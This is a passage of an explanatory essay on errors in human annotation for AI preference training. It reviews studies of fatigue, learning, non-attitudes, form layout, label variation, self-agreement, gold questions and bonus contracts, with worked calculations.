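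Paying for accuracy has more promise than simply paying more. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found that bonuses for good results improved quality on some tasks but not others. They concluded that bonuses help only where extra effort leads to a better answer. A bonus might persuade R-0417 to check both boiler emails for the date the heating failed, but it can't give her a preference between two equally good emails. Rewarding her for matching the majority might only teach her to guess what others will say.

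### Annotators also learn

Practice can improve labels, while fatigue makes them worse. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 25 annotators, who were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. They read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and picked out techniques such as flattery from a list of 20. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the last week, so that their early and late labels could be compared.

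Annotators were faster the second time (5.9 minutes per dialogue, down from 6.6) and more confident. Agreement among experts rose from 0.383 to 0.405 on a chance-corrected scale, while agreement among the other annotators barely changed. Experts also listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence (3.3 per dialogue, up from 2.3). An AI model predicted the labels in the main set slightly better when shown 30 of the later examples than when shown 30 of the earlier ones (0.536 versus 0.521).

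This is consistent with learning, but it doesn't prove that the later labels were more accurate. There were no known right answers, and annotators may have remembered dialogues from the first round. They had also attended a session after the first round and before the main work to clear up misunderstandings. The later labels may have been better examples for the model only because the same people also labelled the main set after that session. The annotators rated the workload as heavier the second time (61 compared with 51) and their own performance as worse. Markiewicz and colleagues think this is because learners were noticing more of their own mistakes, but tired people might give the same ratings.

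Learning can also happen within a single session. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite earlier studies in which crowdworkers' labels became more reliable toward the end of a session. Their own data came from 44 computer science students who labelled tweets about a US presidential debate. The researchers compared each student's first 25 tweets with the next 25. Classifiers trained on the students' labels for easy tweets did up to 6% better once the students had had some practice. The researchers left out anything after the fiftieth tweet to avoid the effects of fatigue, so their comparison covers only the part of a session where learning is most likely to outweigh fatigue.

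### Separating practice, fatigue and changing material

The trend in accuracy over a session combines these effects. If practice raises accuracy by six percentage points and fatigue lowers it by six, the trend is flat. If the hard items also come last, accuracy falls even though the annotator is no worse than when she started. The stable averages in Hata and colleagues' data and the falling agreement on the Setswana tweets could both mix several of these effects.

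An experiment could separate the effects. Suppose 200 annotators label the same 300 chatbot answers, and experts have settled the right labels in advance.

1. The software shuffles the answers separately for each annotator. Hard items are then equally likely at every point, so changing material can't produce an average trend.
2. After 150 answers, a randomly chosen half of the annotators take a 20-minute break while the rest continue. At answer 160, both groups have had the same practice, so higher accuracy among the rested group points to fatigue in the others.
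3. The software offers a bonus for correct labels in randomly chosen blocks of 25. If accuracy rises in those blocks, the annotators had been holding back effort.
4. Everyone returns the next morning for new answers of similar difficulty. They are about as rested as on the first morning, so any improvement is probably due to practice.

The researchers would have to pay people to finish, or at least record who left and when. Otherwise tired and careless people might drop out, making the remaining group look better. The researchers would also need to count misses and false alarms separately, because a break can change how readily people flag something without making them more accurate. The mammogram readers recalled more women after a break, and most of the extra recalls were false alarms. Offering the bonus both with and without a break would show whether money can make up for lack of rest.

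### Could strain push preferences in one direction?

Low effort and fatigue tend to make labels more random or shift them toward a default. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain might also lead attentive annotators to prefer a different kind of answer. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father has died. Answer A offers sympathy throughout, while answer B offers a sentence of sympathy and then suggests a grief counsellor. After weeks of reading about abuse and self-harm, an annotator may find B cold and choose A. Her label accurately reports her judgment that day, so it isn't misreporting, but that judgment reflects her working conditions as well as the answers.

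Psychological strain could come from distressing prompts in the comparison work itself, or from safety labelling that the same annotators do at other times. If annotators share an employer, a schedule and similar material, their labels might all shift in the same direction. Most public evidence of this strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little of it covers people who compare chatbot answers.

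Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. For four of them, they state what they would expect if developers had simply trained a model to sound warm:

| If strain has shifted the labels | If training simply favoured a warm tone |
|---|---|
| Annotators increasingly prefer unconditional validation as their exposure to distressing content grows | Preferences stay stable |
| Models give more emotional validation mainly on prompts about trauma or loneliness | Warmth rises about equally on all prompts |
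| Models trained with different groups of annotators differ most on prompts about trauma | No contrasting prediction |
| On distress prompts, models validate feelings much more than they suggest help or next steps | Validation and suggestions are balanced |
| On borderline prompts, such as hints of suicidal thoughts, models offer support more often than stock refusals | Refusals are more common and more formulaic |

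The first prediction is that annotators' own preferences change with exposure. Even in companies' private records, the annotators with the most exposure would also have the most practice, so a change in their preferences could be due to learning or to different prompts. The hypothesis would look weaker if preferences stayed stable over time after controlling for prompt topic, model version and changes to the guidelines.

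The other predictions concern models' answers, which depend on much more than annotators' moods. For example, a company may want an emotionally engaging product, or its hidden instructions to the model may change the tone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot that gives 200 prompts to three versions of the open model Tulu 3, saved at successive stages of training. The pilot would test only whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. Even a clear difference between versions would not show that strained annotators had caused it, because GPT-4o, not a human, rated the new comparisons for the preference-training stage.

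The paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit plan but does not show that the hypothesis is true. A direct test would compare the same people's choices under neutral and stressful conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that such a test would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

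## Can the causes of a wrong label be told apart?

Suppose the software shows R-0417 the boiler emails again two weeks later, and this time she picks A. The two entries can't both record a settled preference, but the change doesn't show what went wrong. She may have skimmed the emails on one of the days, lost concentration, hit the wrong button, or never had a preference. Each of these causes may need a different remedy, as Harvey and colleagues argue of annotation problems in general.

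The table lists the observations expected under each cause. Some entries come from the experiments on slips and fatigue, and others follow from the definition of the cause. Cells that share a letter overlap, so the observation they describe can't separate those causes on its own.

| Cause | Same item again | Position in the session | Response time | Item difficulty | Pay or reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
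| Deliberate misreporting | Random clicks flip (a); a fixed false answer repeats (b) | No steady trend (c) | Short (d), or padded | May not matter | An accuracy bonus may help (f); reminders do little |
| Low effort | Flips (a) | No steady trend (c) | Short (d) | Worse on hard items (e) | An accuracy bonus helps (f) |
| Fatigue | Flips (a), mostly when one showing comes late | Worse with time on task, better after rest | Long, or short when the annotator cuts corners (d) | Worse on hard items (e) | A bonus helps for a while (f); rest helps more |
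| Memory slip | Flips (a) | Worse after a long gap since the category last appeared | Ordinary (g) | Worse on rare categories | A reminder of the categories helps (h) |
| Misunderstood category | Same wrong answer (b) | No steady trend (c) | Ordinary (g) | Wrong on one kind of item, even easy ones | A clearer definition helps (h); pay does not |
| Non-attitude | Flips (a) | No steady trend (c) | Short (d) or ordinary (g) | Worst where there is little to prefer | Pay can't supply an opinion; a "no preference" option helps |
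| Question wording | Same answer to the same wording (b), another to new wording | Depends on which question came first | Ordinary (g) | Largest effect on borderline items (e) | Pay does little; new wording changes the answers |

A different answer when an annotator is asked again is weak evidence for any one cause, because five of the seven causes would be expected to produce it. It is most useful for ruling out a misunderstood category, since an annotator who has misunderstood it should give the same wrong answer again.

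Many of the predictions that distinguish one cause from another can be tested only by changing the conditions of work. If R-0417's flips become rare whenever the project pays a bonus for accuracy, low effort is the likely cause. If they continue despite the bonus, fall mostly on pairs of near-identical answers, and stop once the form offers a "no preference" button, non-attitudes are more likely. Real logs probably contain wrong labels with different causes, so tests like these can estimate how much each cause contributes but will rarely identify the cause of a single label.

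### What repeated items can show

Repeats allow researchers to estimate an error rate without knowing the right answers. Suppose each item has two possible answers, and an annotator gets each one wrong with probability e, independently on each occasion. She agrees with herself if she is right both times or wrong both times:

self-agreement A = (1 − e)² + e²

If e is 10%, self-agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Solving for e gives the error rate from the agreement:

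e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

An agreement of 82% then gives an error rate of 10%. An error rate of 90% also solves the equation, because someone who is wrong nine times out of ten is as consistent as someone who is wrong one time in ten.

An annotator's two answers are not independent if she remembers the first. Suppose she recalls 30% of her first answers and copies them. Agreement rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.82, or 87.4%, and the formula gives an error rate of 6.8%, although she is still wrong 10% of the time. Waiting longer before repeating the questions reduces copying, but it also gives her more time to change her mind for good reasons.

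Other departures from the assumptions matter as much:

| What the annotator does | True share wrong | Self-agreement | Error rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets 10% wrong, independently each time | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| Does the same, but copies 30% of second answers from memory | 10% | 87.4% | 6.8% |
| Guesses on the hardest 20% of items and gets the rest right | 10% | 90% | 5.3% |
| Misunderstands a category that covers 10% of items | 10% | 100% | 0% |
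| Has no preference on 36% of items and mentally tosses a coin | Undefined | 82% | 10% |

The first and last annotators both have a self-agreement of 82%, but the first makes slips, while the last has no opinion on more than a third of the items and answers those at random. Showing each item a third time wouldn't distinguish them, because each would give the same answer all three times on 73% of items. A fourth showing would, because the first annotator would split two against two on 4.9% of items and the last on 13.5%. But each extra showing also makes it easier for annotators to remember their earlier answers.

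### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers met this problem long before AI developers did. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea of the non-attitude to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when people were asked the same political questions months apart, their two sets of answers often had little relation to each other. Many respondents seemed to have no stable attitude to measure. Later research found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers, which suggests that without that option, some people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

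A constructed preference contains more information than a non-attitude, where there is no preference to recover however many times the developer asks. The person does weigh some considerations, but which ones depends on how and when she is asked. For example, people react differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate", and some choose option A over B but give B the higher score when they rate the two separately. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that a developer can defensibly train on her choices.

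To look for both in AI data, they searched PRISM and PluriHarms for cases where one person had rated the same or similar material more than once. Software scored how similar the prompts were, with 1 meaning identical text. The cut-off was 0.90 for PRISM and 0.70 for PluriHarms, which has no exact repeats. A pair counted as inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, about one standard deviation of such differences. By this rule, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

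Neither percentage is an error rate. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical chatbot answers. In the other 70, the annotator was scoring two different answers and may have been right to prefer one. The PRISM figure is also hard to reconcile with other numbers in the same paper. An appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs at the 0.90 cut-off, 54.9% of them inconsistent, and the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. The larger count probably includes different models' answers to the same prompt, which the ratings are meant to distinguish.

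The PluriHarms inconsistency rate has a similar weakness, because it includes ratings that the paper's own appendix classifies as consistent. The rate covers seven pairs of prompts rated by 100 people. In four of the pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, they expected people to rate a request for a graphic story about animal abuse as more harmful than a milder version. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator rated the prompt judged more harmful over 15 points higher, which the appendix counts as consistent. Excluding those cases reduces the rate from 35.7% to about a fifth.

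The other three pairs give cleaner evidence, because the researchers judged that both prompts made the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request to maximize the reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. However, a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and someone who knows little about reactors might honestly take the second request for a question about efficiency.

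### Is it only inattention?

The 44 exact repeats from PRISM, each with the same prompt, answer and model, avoid the problem of equivalence. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by what the annotator had been rating:

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
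| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics and politics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for a piece of work | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the view that inattention explains all 44 cases. They say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that inconsistency varies with wording and type of content, which random carelessness would not explain. If inattention were the only cause, clearer instructions and the removal of careless annotators would solve most of the problem.

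Some evidence supports the reply. In PluriHarms, gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 24.2% of comparisons for the reactor pair but only 5.0% for a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Uniform random clicking would not produce that difference. But low effort might, because it causes more errors on hard items and the reactor prompts take closer reading. An annotator who passes an attention check was reading at that moment, though she may still click through a greeting an hour later.

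Sorting the causes by content after the fact can't settle the dispute. The researchers used content to decide which conflicting scores were non-attitudes, then cited the match between generic content and non-attitudes as support for their categories. Their method made that match likely from the start. When the chatbot merely repeated the user's question and one annotator scored it 47 and 1, the researchers attributed the 47 to careless reading. Careless reading could equally explain why the greeting was scored 10, 50 and 100.

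Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what annotators were thinking and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. An experiment could do better by giving half the annotators a "no basis for judging" button and the other half a bonus for matching their earlier scores. A drop in clashes in the first group would point to non-attitudes. A drop in the second could mean that annotators took more care, although some might just have tried harder to remember their scores.

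The finding that 18.6% of majority harm verdicts flip is based on a different measure. AI models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator with at least five ratings in a theme, the researchers divided the variance of those ratings by the variance of randomly chosen sets of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings within a theme are no more alike than a random set of their ratings. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if the majority rated it above 50.

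According to the appendix, 17 prompts changed verdict when the draws came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. Together, these 28 flips would match the headline figure if there were about 150 prompts, in which case removing the less consistent half flips only about 11% of them. The ratio also penalises people who make sharp distinctions. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about how schools store grades and 95 to a request for a pupil's address has good reason to vary a lot within the privacy theme. The flips therefore show that the verdict depends on who rates the prompt, but they don't show that the excluded annotators lacked opinions. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so developers could not screen for it in advance.

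### Wording, order and screen layout

The annotation form can change an annotator's answer even when she is attentive and has an opinion. Survey researchers have known for decades that asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements gets different results from asking whether it should "allow" them, and that such changes in wording affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts.

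*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested how task layout affects labels for AI training. The researchers randomly assigned 917 US workers on Prolific to five versions of a task. Each worker read up to 50 tweets and judged whether each contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All versions used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

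| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

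The share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across versions, a difference of about 600 labels out of 9,000. Because workers were assigned to versions at random, the layout is the best explanation for the larger differences. But the data can't show whether the layout caused any single label, because we don't know how the same worker would have labelled the same tweet in another version.

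An earlier study by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarize, also found that question order affected labels. With both questions on one screen, annotators labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. With hate speech first on separate screens, the figures were 46.6% and 35.4%, and with offensive language first they were 39.3% and 33.8%. Splitting the questions reduced offensive labels in this study but increased them in the later one. Layout affected labels in both, but a developer couldn't use either study to predict the direction of the effect on a new project.

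The reasons for the differences are also uncertain. When workers judged all their tweets on one question before starting the other, they applied each label less often when its question came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second batch. But someone who has just marked 15 tweets as hate speech may then read "offensive" more narrowly. Giving a random half of the workers a break between batches would help separate the two explanations, because a rest should reduce fatigue but not remove the contrast between the questions.

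It is unclear whether any of the layouts produces errors. If each tweet has one correct label, at least some layouts push people away from it. If several labels are defensible, the layout affects which one people give, and the developer has partly chosen the result by designing the screen.

### Error or another valid reading?

Some researchers argue that much of what developers treat as error isn't error. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, which can arise because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is uncertain, people genuinely disagree, or several answers are correct. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the conflicting views can't all be valid.

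Much of the work on separating variation from error uses natural language inference, a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, two annotators might be asked whether "The landlord knows about the boiler" follows from "The tenant emailed the landlord about the boiler." One assumes that landlords read their email and says it follows. The other says it doesn't, because the email may be unopened. No one could tell from their labels alone that both had read carefully.

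Asking annotators to explain their labels helps tell the causes apart. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected such explanations and found that people often chose different labels because they were judging different parts of the sentence. In about 13% of the dataset, people gave the same label but had understood the text differently. Agreement can therefore hide different interpretations as well as shared mistakes.

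In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label. Two months later, the same four judged all the label-and-explanation pairs, including their own, without knowing who had written them. If an annotator rejects her own earlier label and reason, the label looks like an error. If she still accepts it and a colleague stands by a different label, the difference looks like legitimate variation. The dataset can also be used to test software that detects labelling errors. GPT-4 outperformed the other methods in this test but did worse than people.

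This procedure should catch slips and careless labels, because the annotator can correct them on a second look. It won't catch a misunderstood category, since she will apply the same mistaken rule when she reviews her work. Her approval also doesn't guarantee that the first label was deliberate, because the choice blindness experiments suggest that people sometimes find good reasons for a choice they never made.

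Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn the problem into a statistical model. For annotator i, item j and occasion t:

tendency to label correctly = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the item's true value, β_j is how hard the item is for everyone, ρ_i is the annotator's lasting tendencies, and σ_ijt is temporary conditions such as fatigue, hunger or distraction. A curve like the one in the Bradley-Terry model turns the sum into a probability. For tasks with more than one valid answer, the model adds a term δ_ij for how annotator i interprets item j, so each annotator can have their own correct label.

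Chew and colleagues applied the model to *VariErr NLI* with two definitions of error. A label was wrong under the first if it differed from the consensus, and under the second if its annotator later rejected it. The typical chances in the table are converted from the fitted odds, and the spreads are standard deviations on the model's log-odds scale.

| | Departs from the consensus | Rejected by its own author |
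|---|---|---|
| Typical chance of error | 18% | 7% |
| Spread between items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Spread between annotators | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Odds of error on ambiguous items, relative to others | 9.05 times | 0.68 times |

The main source of error depends on how error is defined. If an error is a label that differs from the consensus, the item matters most. An item one standard deviation harder than average raises the chance of error from 18% to 32%, while an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average raises it only to 23%. If an error is a label that the annotator rejects on self-review, nearly all of the variation is between annotators. On ambiguous items, annotators often disagree with the majority and then stand by their answer, as they should if both readings are valid.

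Chew and colleagues defined ambiguity from the annotation patterns themselves, so part of the ninefold difference may result from that definition. The spread between annotators is based on only four people, one or two of whom may have judged their own past work more harshly than the others did.

The framework's categories are also broader than those in the table of causes. Fatigue, distraction and slips all fall under σ. A lasting habit of low effort falls under ρ, along with poor training and strong political views. A consistent but unusual reading of "helpful" could be a bias (ρ) or a valid interpretation (δ), and the labels would look the same. To decide which, someone has to read the guideline and judge whether it allows that reading.

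Chew and colleagues propose another check, based on annotators' reviews of one another. If most rejections fall on the same items no matter who reviews them, the task probably has one shared answer that is sometimes hard to find. If certain pairs of annotators reliably accept each other's reasoning and reject everyone else's, the task probably has several stable readings, and a developer should hesitate before merging them into a single label.

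### How often researchers ask twice

Most of these methods need the same person to judge the same material more than once, and researchers seldom arrange that. They measure self-agreement far less often than agreement between annotators, according to 2025 work by Abercrombie and colleagues cited in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026). Cost is one reason. Repeats also lengthen the work, which can make annotators tired and careless, according to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020).

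For preference labels, Amidei suggests looking for contradictions within a single session. If an annotator prefers email A to B and B to C, she should also prefer A to C. But someone choosing at random passes this test 48% of the time when the form allows ties and 75% of the time when it doesn't. The test therefore works poorly for forced choices, the format in which non-attitudes are hardest to see. A careful annotator can also fail the test if she compares one pair on tone and another on accuracy. Amidei set out the theory and left an extensive evaluation for later.

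Shvets's own data suggest that an expert can have low self-agreement without being careless. One reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, then repeated the task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The reader had designed the categories, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. The boundaries between segments were fairly stable, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.73, but kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the reader gave the same sequence of functions but started each one a step earlier or later about twice as often as chance would predict. The data come from one person, and Shvets designed the test after noticing the pattern. Still, random clicking would be unlikely to produce this pattern, and the self-agreement score alone would not reveal it.

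For a basic repeat check, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others between an item and its repeat, so that each annotator has at least 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add only $250 to a $5,000 job. But so few repeats give a rough estimate for each person. An annotator whose long-run self-agreement is 82% will match her earlier answers on 13 to 19 of 20 repeats about 96% of the time. The formula gives an error rate of 23% for 13 matches and 3% for 19. Twenty repeats can raise suspicion about someone who clicks at random and matches about ten times, but they can't reliably rank two ordinary annotators.

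## Which checks catch careless or false annotations?

Giving annotators the same item more than once can reveal those who contradict themselves, but an annotator who pastes every item into a chatbot may still answer consistently. Developers therefore also use other checks, each of which records a different part of the work.

| Check | What it records | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
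| Gold questions | Answers to items with known answers | Random clicking, a misunderstood category | A chatbot's correct answers; skimming, if the questions are easy |
| Attention checks | Whether the annotator followed an instruction placed in an item | Clicking without reading | Carelessness on all the other items |
| Time thresholds | Time between opening and submitting | Answers too fast for anyone to have read the item | Waiting before submitting |
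| Repeated-label thresholds | Long runs of one label | Clicking the same button throughout | Random clicking |
| Keystroke and paste records | Typing, deletions, pasting, changes of window | Text pasted from elsewhere | Text retyped from a phone |
| Screenshots | The screen at intervals | A chatbot left open | Brief visits, a second device |
| Human review | Labels and written reasons | Reasons that contradict the label or ignore the item | A plausible reason for a careless choice |
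| AI-text detectors | The style of written text | Unedited chatbot prose | A delegated choice with a reason in the annotator's own words |
| Model judges | A model's own verdict on the item | Labels that conflict with that verdict | Delegation to a similar model |

### How many honest raters fail a gold-question test?

Suppose a project has 1,000 raters, and 50 of them click at random. To stay on the project, each must get at least 14 of 20 gold questions right, and every question has two options. For a rater who answers a share a of such questions correctly, the chance of failing is

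P(fail) = Σ C(20, k) · a^k · (1 − a)^(20−k), summed from k = 0 to k = 13

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of 20. A guesser has an a of 0.5 and a 94% chance of failing, so about 47 of the 50 guessers fail. The number of honest raters who fail depends on how clear the questions are:

| Pass mark | Accuracy of honest raters | Guessers who fail (of 50) | Honest raters who fail (of 950) | Honest share of those who fail |
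|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 90% | 47 | 2 | 5% |
| 14 of 20 | 75% | 47 | 203 | 81% |
| 12 of 20 | 75% | 37 | 39 | 51% |
| 26 of 40 | 75% | 48 | 52 | 52% |

When the questions are clear, failing is strong evidence of guessing. If the questions are ambiguous enough that honest raters get only 75% right, more than four in five of the people who fail are honest, and a client who removes everyone who fails loses a fifth of its honest raters. Lowering the pass mark to 12 keeps most of these raters but also lets 13 guessers pass. Doubling the number of questions works better, though about half of those who fail are still honest.

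Even 75% may be optimistic for preference work. Wu notes that researchers and annotators agreed on only 63% of comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. If a developer made an answer key from the recorded choices for 20 of those comparisons, picked at random, a rater who matches the recorded choices 63% of the time would have a 65% chance of failing.

Gold questions for preference work should therefore be pairs on which nearly every attentive person would agree, such as a polite email to a landlord against one that insults him. This makes the test fairer to careful raters but also easier for skimmers to pass, because they can often answer such questions at a glance. Half-hearted work is also hard to catch. Someone who reads half the items, gets 90% of those right and clicks at random on the rest has an accuracy of 70%, and passes the 14-of-20 test 61% of the time. An annotator who consults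 a good chatbot may score higher than the honest raters.

### Choosing the questions and paying a bonus

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose a way to find suitable questions automatically. They want items with near-certain answers that also look like the rest of the work, because an annotator who can spot the test items could save her effort for them. Their method runs an existing reward model on the unlabelled comparisons and scores each one:

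certainty = 2 × |½ − p̂|

Here p̂ is the model's predicted chance that the first answer wins. The score is 0 when the model is undecided and close to 1 when it is nearly sure. The comparisons with the highest scores become candidates, and human experts can then weed out bad ones. On most of the six preference datasets the researchers tried, the model's pick matched the recorded choice on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons. (One of the six, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's ratings instead of people's.)

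This method rewards raters for agreeing with the reward model. If the model is confidently wrong about some kind of answer, for example because it overrates long ones, careful raters will fail questions about such answers and lose their bonus. The expert filter would have to catch these cases.

The paper also analyses how to pay people on the basis of gold questions, using what economists call a principal-agent model. A company (the principal) wants careful labels but can't observe how much effort the annotator (the agent) makes. It offers a base fee, plus a bonus if her answers to n gold questions pass a test. She knows the terms and chooses the level of effort that gives her the best balance of

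value of her pay − cost of her effort

In the model, the annotator eases off as the company adds gold questions. A longer test measures her effort more precisely, so she needs less of a safety margin and can work only just above the pass mark. To keep her working at the level it wants, the company has to raise the mark, which brings back some of her risk of missing the bonus through bad luck. If her effort stayed fixed somewhere above the mark, that risk would shrink exponentially as the company added gold questions.

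The main theorem shows that, under a well-designed bonus contract that induces the desired effort, the remaining uncertainty over whether an annotator gets her bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. No contract of this type can guarantee a faster rate in every case. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 would cut the uncertainty by about 58%. In the model, annotators dislike risk, so the uncertainty costs the company money: someone who could work as agreed and still lose her bonus will want higher pay. If annotators cared only about average pay, the uncertainty would not raise the company's costs, and a single gold question would be enough.

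The theorem depends on annotators reducing their effort when they would still pass. Hata and colleagues' study of image labellers gives some reason to doubt this, since those who already met a low standard did not reduce their effort. The model may fit better where annotators can work out the pass mark and have months to learn how little effort is enough.

Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two chatbot answers. Each person made nine comparisons, including two gold questions, and could earn a bonus of half the base fee by getting both gold questions right. For 45 people, the gold questions were ordinary comparisons in which a reward model favored one answer with more than 99.99% confidence. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence identifying each as an attention check and stating which answer to select.

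| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven items if both were right | Accuracy if at least one was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary comparisons separated careful annotators from careless ones somewhat better, but the difference between the two gaps is only about four points, or less than a third of one question per person. With 45 people in each group, that could easily be chance. The other seven items were chosen for having fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well gold questions predict accuracy on items with less clear answers. It also doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered one.

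### Checking against an expert or against oneself

A company can also have an expert relabel some of an annotator's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why this works badly for preferences. In their model, the annotator judges a share η of items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. She then agrees with the expert with probability

(1 + c·η) / 2

where c measures how strongly careful annotators and the expert lean the same way. If each of them has a 60% chance of preferring answer A on every pair, c is only 0.04. A fully careful annotator would agree with the expert 52% of the time, and someone tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time. If both have a 95% chance of choosing A, the careful annotator's agreement rises to about 90%.

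The researchers calculated that, for three of the four preference datasets they examined, a company would need to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator to reduce errors to a reasonable level, even if the checker knew exactly how people's preferences were split. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would mean relabelling a few hundred. An expert with that much time could label the data directly, and the company would still need a way to check the expert.

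The researchers recommend repeated items instead. They assume that an annotator who judges an item carefully both times gives the same answer, except for a small probability δ that her preference wavers and she answers at random. If she is careful on a share η of items, she agrees with herself with probability (1 + (1 − δ)·η) / 2. With δ at 2%, a fully careful annotator matches herself 99% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items does so 89% of the time. This ten-point gap is a much clearer signal than the two-point gap in the expert example.

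The advantage depends on where the disagreement comes from. If 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, each of them can be perfectly consistent. But if each annotator chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, a careful annotator repeats her own answer only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time, which is no better than her agreement with the expert. The evidence on constructed preferences suggests that people's answers on close calls often vary in this way, so a δ of 2% looks optimistic for them.

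*How Humans Help LLMs* also compares bonuses with pay that rises steadily with each consistent answer. Under steady pay, one unlucky inconsistency costs the annotator a small sum instead of the whole bonus. The company's loss from not being able to observe effort therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checked items, so checking 100 items instead of 25 cuts the loss by 75%. No other type of contract improves on that rate. These comparisons are calculations based on existing datasets and assumed attitudes to risk. A real annotator paid for consistency could also achieve it without careful judgment, by writing down her first answers or always choosing the longer response.

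### Attention checks, speed and repeated labels

An attention check that tells the annotator to select Response 2 can catch a person or a simple script that clicks without reading. Passing it only shows that the annotator read that sentence, and a chatbot given the whole item would probably pass too, so Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recommend adding instructions and questions aimed at AI.

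Time thresholds are most convincing at the extremes. Two 300-word answers take 2.4 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an annotator who submits a choice after 15 seconds can't have read both in full. A two-minute threshold would be harder to defend, because some people read quickly and an expert may spot a fatal error in the first line. In the Setswana project, speed was also a poor predictor of disagreement. Workers can get around a minimum time by waiting.

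Limits on repeated labels should depend on how common each label is. Suppose a project flags anyone who gives the same label ten times in a row, and an annotator correctly labels 200 items in random order. If the items are evenly divided between two labels, she has about a one in six chance of being flagged. If 90% of the items are harmless, she will produce about seven such runs on average. For preference comparisons, the software can randomize which answer appears on the left, so a careful annotator should choose the left one about half the time. A long run of left-hand choices is then more suspicious than a long run of "harmless" labels.

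None of these checks would reliably find a label that the software recorded wrongly. Participants in Wu's choice blindness experiment needed a 95% approval rate, passed an anti-bot check, couldn't copy and paste, and had to write justifications of a minimum length. They still missed most of the swapped answers, and their justifications for swapped answers did not differ in length or timing from those for their real choices.

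### Keystrokes, pasting and screenshots

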